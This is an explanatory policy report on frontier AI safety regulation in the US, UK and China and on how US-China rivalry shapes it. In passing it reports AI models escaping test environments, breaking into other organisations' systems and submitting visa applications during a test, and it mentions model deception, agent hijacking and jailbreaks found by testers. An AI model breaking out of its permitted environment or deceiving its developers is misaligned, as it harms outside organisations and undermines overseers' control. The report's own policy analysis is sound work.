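# Frontier AI Safety in the United States, the United Kingdom and China, and the Effect of US-China Competition on Safety Effort

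## Who is competing at the frontier, and what counts as safety effort?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the companies that build them. In early December 2026, nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese. Governments and developers in both countries accept that such models could do serious harm. Many Americans also think that falling behind China would itself be a serious harm. These two worries conflict because testing a model for longer takes time that a country in a race may feel it does not have. Judging whether competition with China makes Americans take less care requires knowing who the competitors are, how far apart they are, and what counts as taking care.

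### The developers

In the United States, Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes GPT and Google makes Gemini. Meta also trains large models, as does SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's company xAI and its Grok models. Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Gemini, has its headquarters in London but is owned by an American company. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, lists Gemini under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

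China has more competing developers than the United States. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. DeepSeek was obscure until early 2025, when its success knocked about $1 trillion off the value of American technology shares. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models, and the start-up Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI, makes GLM. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares. Its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, is relevant here mostly for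 its safety work.

### How far ahead is the United States?

About half a year. Recent estimates run from four to nine months, depending on who does the measuring and on what tasks.

To estimate how many months one model lags behind another, CAISI gives many models the same tasks in software, science, mathematics and hacking. It then fits a statistical model, of a kind exam boards also use, that puts every AI model on one scale. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which raises an even chance to about ten in eleven. The lag is the time between the release dates of two models with similar scores. CAISI matched GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. On hacking alone, the match was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026, a lag of four months. Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had tested DeepSeek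 V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's index showed Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the lead at six to nine months in November 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks a slightly different gap, between closed models and those that anyone can download, the best of which are mostly Chinese. In July it estimated that gap at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well on three new tests as an Anthropic model from June.

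Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead, which looks far more dramatic. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported an estimate by Bloomberg's research arm that the gap was 6% in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at 3% by October. These percentages can't be converted into months, and they can shrink just because a test has become so easy that it no longer separates good models. In CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 93%. On an unpublished test that requires a model to rewrite a working program in another language, they scored 42% and 80%. No developer could have trained on the unpublished test,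 which is a good reason to give it more weight.

The same caution applies to the most striking recent result. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading American one, on a widely used composite index. But AISI's tests put Kimi level with an Anthropic model four months older, which AISI noted was not Anthropic's most capable.

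The gap also tends to be wider on long tasks. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged between 28 and 29. In a separate set of 41 hacking tasks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did in about 20.

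Every estimate of the lead in months is based on when companies release their models, so it partly reflects how cautious the leader is. If an American developer finishes a model and then spends three months testing it before release, the measured lead shrinks by three months, even though no Chinese developer has got any closer.

### Compute and export controls

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. The American advantage in compute is much larger. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, projects a gap of six to seven times in 2027, or 12 times if Washington enforces its rules strictly. Across the paper's scenarios, the gap could be anywhere from three to 17 times by 2030, depending on American policy and on how many advanced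 chips China makes itself.

Spending follows a similar pattern. In his testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) noted that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

The US created much of the compute gap deliberately through export controls, which limit sales abroad of advanced chips, the equipment for making them and, since 2026, access to some models. The first Trump administration stopped the Chinese company Huawei from having its chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and again in 2023. Chinese developers could still rent American chips in data centres in other countries. According to Rhodium Group,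 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole in November 2026.

The United States has seven times the compute but is only half a year ahead. Chan lists several likely reasons: Chinese engineers get more out of each chip, some companies smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and some learn directly from American models. He thinks the controls have slowed China in the near term but have also pushed it to build a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off. Chinese-made chips took nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia, the American market leader, held 90% or more.

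### Open weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Most leading American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the company's own service or a partner's. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

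A company that runs its own closed model can watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, users can strip out the built-in refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as advance notice, since people will be able to do what the best closed model can do today, without its safeguards, some months later.

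That is also why Chinese releases affect American safety even if no American company reacts to them. It suggests that care at one frontier company is not enough.

### The distillation dispute

To distil a model, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the weaker one can learn from that too. AI companies routinely distil their own large models to make small, cheap versions, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model.

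In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing so on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, the six had since late 2024 drawn billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly got around the American companies' ban on use from China by sharing bulk-bought subscriptions and using resellers that hide where requests come from. The agencies say Moonshot used a large amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They concede that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of terms of use.

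The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson said that distillation was common practice, including among American companies, and that some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also offered talks and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports but credited China's progress to its own scientific strength, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

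The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The ministry defended the technique, which the agencies had not attacked, and Xinhua's account doesn't mention the hidden resellers. The American accusation also has inconsistent dates. The agencies say DeepSeek copied several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But Epoch AI dates R1's release to January 2025, GPT-5's to August and Sonnet 4.5's to the end of September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The discrepancy doesn't invalidate the accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on every detail.

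The agencies and Chan differ on how much of China's progress distillation explains. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' development. Chan, speaking five months earlier, thought it could improve a model only so far, and pointed to original Chinese research that American scientists recognise. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from American chips, models and know-how. The second part would presumably grow more slowly if American models did, so its size bears on how much the United States would risk by slowing down.

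### What "safety" covers

People who argue about AI safety often have different dangers in mind. One is misuse, where somebody uses a model to help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Kimi K3's attack on the simulated network is evidence about this danger, and so is CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. Another danger is loss of control, which can happen without an attacker. It means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot readily stop.

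Governments also worry about content that could harm people or social stability, such as fraud, fake videos, material dangerous to children and, especially in China, political speech that the authorities consider destabilising. They also worry about national security, where the danger is that a rival's army or intelligence service will have better AI. Staying ahead of China is itself a safety policy if safety means national security, but it may be neutral or harmful for safety in the other senses.

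Competition may affect these kinds of safety effort in different ways. Fear of China gives an American company good reason to protect its model weights from theft, but much less reason to spend an extra month testing whether its model follows instructions when it isn't being monitored. A claim that competition has made AI more or less safe is therefore of little use unless it specifies the danger.

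### Measuring safety effort

Safety effort here means the money, staff, computing power and testing time that a developer or government uses to reduce the risks of AI, and the delays it accepts for the same purpose. This effort is hard to observe because companies rarely publish safety budgets, and it is unclear what such a budget should include. For example, preventing agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and an AI assistant follows them, is safety work. But any business also wants this protection before it gives an assistant access to its email, so an AI company would pay for much of this work even if it had no concern for safety.

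Test results also do not establish how much effort a developer put into safety. CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than the other open-weight models it tested but easier to hijack than the closed American ones. That comparison is useful, but a developer can score well by luck after little safety work, or score poorly after a great deal of it.

Delay is an equally ambiguous sign of safety effort. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American testers reported on the model between those dates. Outsiders cannot tell whether Moonshot wanted the eleven days for safety checks, for publicity or to prepare the files. American companies' delays are also hard to interpret, since a chip shortage, a bug or a worrying test result can hold up a launch.

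So any judgement of safety effort has to rest on several imperfect measures. The most direct are spending and staffing, when companies disclose them or former employees describe them. Another is testing time, the period that company staff and outside evaluators have with a model before its public release. Testing time is easier to verify than a budget, but a short test with good tools may find more than a long one without them.

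Written commitments are the easiest to compare. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, and readers can check each new version for promises the developer has removed. But a company gives up little by making a promise until that promise stops a launch. Held-back releases are therefore the strongest evidence of the four measures, because the company gives up revenue and perhaps its competitive position. But they are rare, and usually only people inside the company know the real reason for them.

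## What does the US government ask of frontier developers, and how has rivalry with China shaped it?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires an American company to test a frontier model before releasing it. Federal officials instead rely on export controls, companies' public promises, and executive orders, which a president can issue and cancel alone. The binding rules written for frontier safety come from a few states. Officials have often cited China as a reason to keep rules light, yet national security concerns have also led to some of the toughest federal actions toward American AI companies.

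### Biden's reporting duties and their repeal

Federal safety duties for frontier developers began in October 2023 with the Biden White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. A company that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, a level no released model had reached, had to report the training, its protection of the weights and its safety test results to the federal government. This requirement was binding because it rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. But companies only had to report, and could release a model immediately after submitting an alarming test result. The order also treated building safeguards as part of American leadership in AI.

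In the same year, the administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let the institute test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

President Trump cancelled Biden's order, including its reporting duty, soon after taking office in January 2025. Days later he told officials to find and change policies that might hold AI back. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that Trump described safeguards as threats to American technological leadership.

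In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it CAISI and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department also asked it to assess rival countries' models, so CAISI now publishes estimates of how far DeepSeek is behind American models. CAISI can't compel a company to hand over a model, so it tests what companies agree to show it.

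The administration set out its reasons most fully in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" and compares it to the space race. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the administration's whole approach as an effort to win the AI race, particularly against China.

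The plan consisted of recommendations to federal agencies and did not bind companies. It recommended that agencies withhold some AI funding from states whose rules they considered onerous. It also called for research into how models work internally and how to control them, better ways of evaluating models, and government testing for national security risks. CSIS found few concrete details on how officials would carry this out. So in the second half of 2025, the federal government wanted safe models but required almost nothing of the companies building them.

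### The states fill the gap

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. Supporters of the ban warned that America would lose to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

California and New York then passed their own laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. Both laws apply to developers of models above a very high computing threshold, an approach that CSIS traces to Biden's cancelled order.

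A company covered by these laws must write and publish a safety framework for severe harms, though it may redact commercial secrets. American frontier bills generally define a catastrophe as roughly 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must also report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and by a deadline that depends on severity in California. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but RAISE does not.

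CSIS compared these two laws with four other state bills, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, a set of promises that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. Four measures kept recurring:

- a safety framework
- publication of that framework
- an assessment of each model's dangerous abilities
- steps to reduce the risks that the assessment finds

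Agreement on these four was fairly easy because leading companies were already doing much of this. CSIS observes that the bills that became law were the modest ones that resembled industry practice. Still, companies that had only promised to keep a framework are now legally required to do so.

The measures that went beyond industry practice mostly failed. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 after heavy industry opposition. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later state bill in the comparison contains that requirement. New York's drafters wanted outside evaluators to check developers' models, but dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before passing the bill. Both states' laws only require a company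 to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Illinois has since approved a law, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation.

Trump tried to do by executive order part of what the Senate had refused. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), his order of 11 December 2025 aimed to ensure that the United States "wins the AI race" by overriding or penalising burdensome state regulation. It set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal funding. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025), reported that the White House had delayed an earlier draft after opposition in Congress, including from Republicans. The order is the clearest case of officials using the race as a reason to remove safety rules. But an executive order can only direct federal lawyers, not repeal a state law, so it left California's and New York's laws in place.

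### Mythos and the order of June 2026

After a year of reducing regulation, the administration changed its attitude in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and gave only selected users access to it. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems without human help. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering a process that would let companies release such models only "after they've been proven safe". Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did.

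The order that Trump signed in early June, Executive Order 14409, was much milder than Hassett's remark. It set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). It also created a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software flaws and fix them. Lawyers writing for Just Security noted that the president could not have created a licensing system by executive order without authority from a new or existing law, and the order relied on neither.

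About a week later, on 12 June, the government used existing export control law to bar anyone who was not a US citizen from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Fable 5 was the version available to the public. Anthropic withdrew both models, presumably because it had no quick way to check the citizenship of its millions of online users. It restored them on 1 July.

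This was the strictest action the federal government had taken against a frontier developer, and it was binding, but it was also improvised. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, called the decision arbitrary because officials had apparently acted on a report from Amazon of a jailbreak (a way round a model's built-in refusals). They had no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous and had run no formal test. Transformer also raised the possibility that officials simply wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The reported trigger was a weakness in an American model and had no obvious connection to Chinese progress. Barring foreigners would make sense if the government feared that rivals would use the model, but it would do little to stop an American from misusing it or the model itself from acting against its developer's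 wishes.

OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor (2026) warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* that such restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory.

By August the administration had reportedly finished its voluntary framework but would not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. That seems to me a fair description of the incentives, if not of the law, because any developer that had watched Anthropic lose its best models for almost three weeks had good reason to treat a request as an order.

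Some of the loudest complaints came from politicians who wanted more regulation. Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking for a public review process set out in law (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). They argued that clear standards would strengthen national security, because companies and customers would keep building and using trusted American models if they understood the rules. Their use of competition as a reason to regulate properly suggests that talk of rivalry doesn't always push against regulation.

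### The Accord of 29 September

Over the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached outside test environments and, in some cases, broken into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

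*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company monitors what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. This includes monitoring for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for whether the model breaks into systems it was not meant to access. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems they identify.

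The Accord created no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The Biden White House obtained comparable promises in July 2023 (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, AGORA, 2023) and issued its binding order three months later. Trump's Accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures could eventually become law.

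Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory standards, mandatory independent audits, and no weakening of state laws.

In October, Trump appointed a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to follow up. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action was to tell companies to report when their models went rogue. The incident that prompted this was an Anthropic model submitting visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force warned that it would not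 tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every December deadline before anyone outside it has checked any of its models.

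The Accord was a response to American models misbehaving, a problem that would have existed even if China had not been building frontier models. Trump still talked about pressing ahead, and on the day of the signing he promised not to "stifle" the technology.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has produced many proposals but no frontier safety law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had come out of committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

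The main negotiations began with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and that Trahan decided to act after the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities. Their early June draft would have overridden some state laws for three years. According to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, it would also have given CAISI a basis in law and its own funding. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

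In July the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. In a statement published with the bill, Obernolte said that rules had to keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). The July version still set a single national standard. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and there are now two other proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three as they stood on 4 December.

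| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | What it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, developer liability, possible limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before any advanced model's release |
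| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Oversight without binding federal safety standards |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. That is a big change from June, and an even bigger one from the ten-year ban of 2025.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government staff would test a model before the developer used it internally and before its public release, which matters if a company's own engineers are the first people a model could deceive. CAISI could cap how fast a model's capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources go into developing it.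 It could also require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect stop companies from handing that research entirely to AI. The Act would be the first American law to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months to come into force, and the models they were written for may be long out of date by then.

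Any such regime also needs people to run it. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on an earlier blueprint for frontier rules, observing that a requirement to test models before release works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It also questioned the need to build a private industry of assessors from scratch, since a government team might be faster and more independent with only about five frontier companies to check.

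### What Washington puts first

Misuse for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons has received the most consistent attention. It is central to CAISI's work, and it appears in the Accord and in every state bill that CSIS examined. In practice, cyberattacks have received somewhat more attention than these weapons. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, noted that the June order was mainly about cybersecurity. It was a model's ability to find software flaws that changed minds in Washington.

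Officials also want to control who can get American models. The action plan warned against the theft of advanced technology, nearly every framework in the CSIS comparison includes protection for model weights, and the June directive treated access to a model as something to control like a weapons export. This goal is closely tied to keeping the lead over China, which was the declared purpose of the whole policy in 2025.

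Most state bills mention loss of control, but the federal government took little interest in it until American companies' own models began breaking into computer systems. The wording of the federal bills shows the change. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June did not count a model deceiving its developer as a reportable incident, although the state laws did. The July bill did count deception to get around controls if it happened outside a designed test and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

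Rivalry with China may have helped set this order of priorities. A senator who worries about China has an obvious reason to care about stolen weights and cyberattacks, but a model that misleads its own developer looks like a domestic engineering problem.

### Has the China argument weakened American rules?

People who think rivalry with China has shaped US policy can cite statements by politicians and OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance has said that if America paused AI development for safety, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wanted America to out-innovate China and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". In March 2025, in comments on the government's forthcoming action plan, OpenAI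 warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

These are not all equally good evidence. Hegseth was talking about military AI. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere", which shows how high he thought the stakes were but not that he opposed any particular rule. In his best-known speech on regulation, in Paris in February 2025, Vance mainly warned that too much of it could kill a young industry.

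The fight over state laws is better evidence, because people in it cited China as a reason to oppose specific rules. The head of a technology trade group called the ten-year ban "important in the race against China". A lobbyist complained that different rules in every state would "only slow us down", and advertisements for the ban included the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". Trump gave the same reason in his December order. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. In 2025 the administration acted as if it held this belief, whether or not the belief is correct.

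But the argument has had little success in Congress. Its supporters pressed it hardest in the debate over the ten-year ban, which senators of both parties rejected. A year and a half later, the serious federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

The events of 2026 also suggest that fear of China does not reliably prevent safety rules. In June, the administration restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models, the kind of step that Stratfor warned would help Chinese competitors. It did so even though the US lead was not growing. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were catching up in hacking.

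The China argument may still have had an effect. Without it, the June order might have been compulsory, or Congress might have passed legislation by now. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described a White House still sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The administration gives the race with China as one reason for this, but the race's effect is very difficult to separate from that of the other reasons.

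Trump's dislike of regulation has also shaped AI policy, independently of rivalry with China. He cancelled Biden's AI order in his first hours in office, along with much else that Biden had done. Under the action plan, officials were to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from federal AI safety guidance, which has no bearing on competition with China. Others on the right have different reasons for opposing regulation. The James Madison Institute argues that any power to block models will eventually become a political weapon for whoever holds the White House. That worry has some basis after what happened to Anthropic in June, and it doesn't depend on rivalry with China.

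Companies have also lobbied for rules that suit them. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Anthropic talks about slowing down more than any other company, which suggests that a developer's public position may not predict its lobbying.

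OpenAI moved the other way, urging congressional offices on 9 September 2026 to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had warned of being overtaken by the Chinese Communist Party. Competition from China had continued since then, but OpenAI's own agents had started breaking into other people's systems.

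Outside audits are probably the best single test of these explanations, because lawmakers in several places considered requiring them. Legislators in New York and California dropped the idea, and CSIS attributes New York's retreat to fierce opposition. The EU's AI Act doesn't require audits either, and they were controversial among legislators there, who had no lead over China to protect. This looks more like the result of companies' dislike of outside inspection than of governments' fear of China. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents, six American companies promised the president that they would hire auditors, though competition with China had changed little.

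## What does the United Kingdom put first, and what can it influence?

The British government tests frontier models but doesn't regulate them. AISI has examined American models since 2023 and now examines Chinese ones too, but no British law requires developers to cooperate. Britain is a useful comparison with the United States because it worries about the same dangers but has almost no frontier companies. Since Britain has no lead over China, fear of losing one can't explain why it has been slow to regulate.

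### From safety to security

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted a summit of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce his government had started that year with £100 million.

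The Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the announcement, republished in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. SecurityInformed listed cyberattacks, fraud and weapons development among these risks, and reported that the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Ministers said the institute would not deal with freedom of speech.

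AISI continued its research on loss of control after the name change. Five months later it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to keep them under control when they don't. The fund began with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 grants, to researchers in eight countries. Some of the money and computing power comes from AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

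AISI's most prominent warning of 2026 was also about loss of control. On 29 November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute believes, though it is "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). AISI also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

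### What AISI does

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief technology officer and chief scientist both used to work at OpenAI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year. The £120 million is not an annual budget, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the British institute is clearly better funded.

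AISI's best-known work is testing models before release, when a developer can still fix what the testers find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI also tests models after release, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), described a test for biological misuse in which four AISI experts tried to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm.

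AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combined two years of results from more than 30 models. The institute graded hacking tasks by the experience a person would need, and models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In every system they examined, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful questions. However, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

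That second result suggests that a developer's safety effort can make a large difference within months. Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to get around would stop most casual users, though probably not a determined group with the right skills. They also do little to protect an open-weight model.

The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. This may be one of Britain's more durable forms of influence, since evaluators who use the same tools can repeat each other's tests and compare the results. This influence also doesn't depend on any company's permission.

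### Where legislation stands

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but no such bill has appeared. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to stay aligned with the Trump administration. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, did not mention a dedicated AI bill either. The speech did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled conditions.

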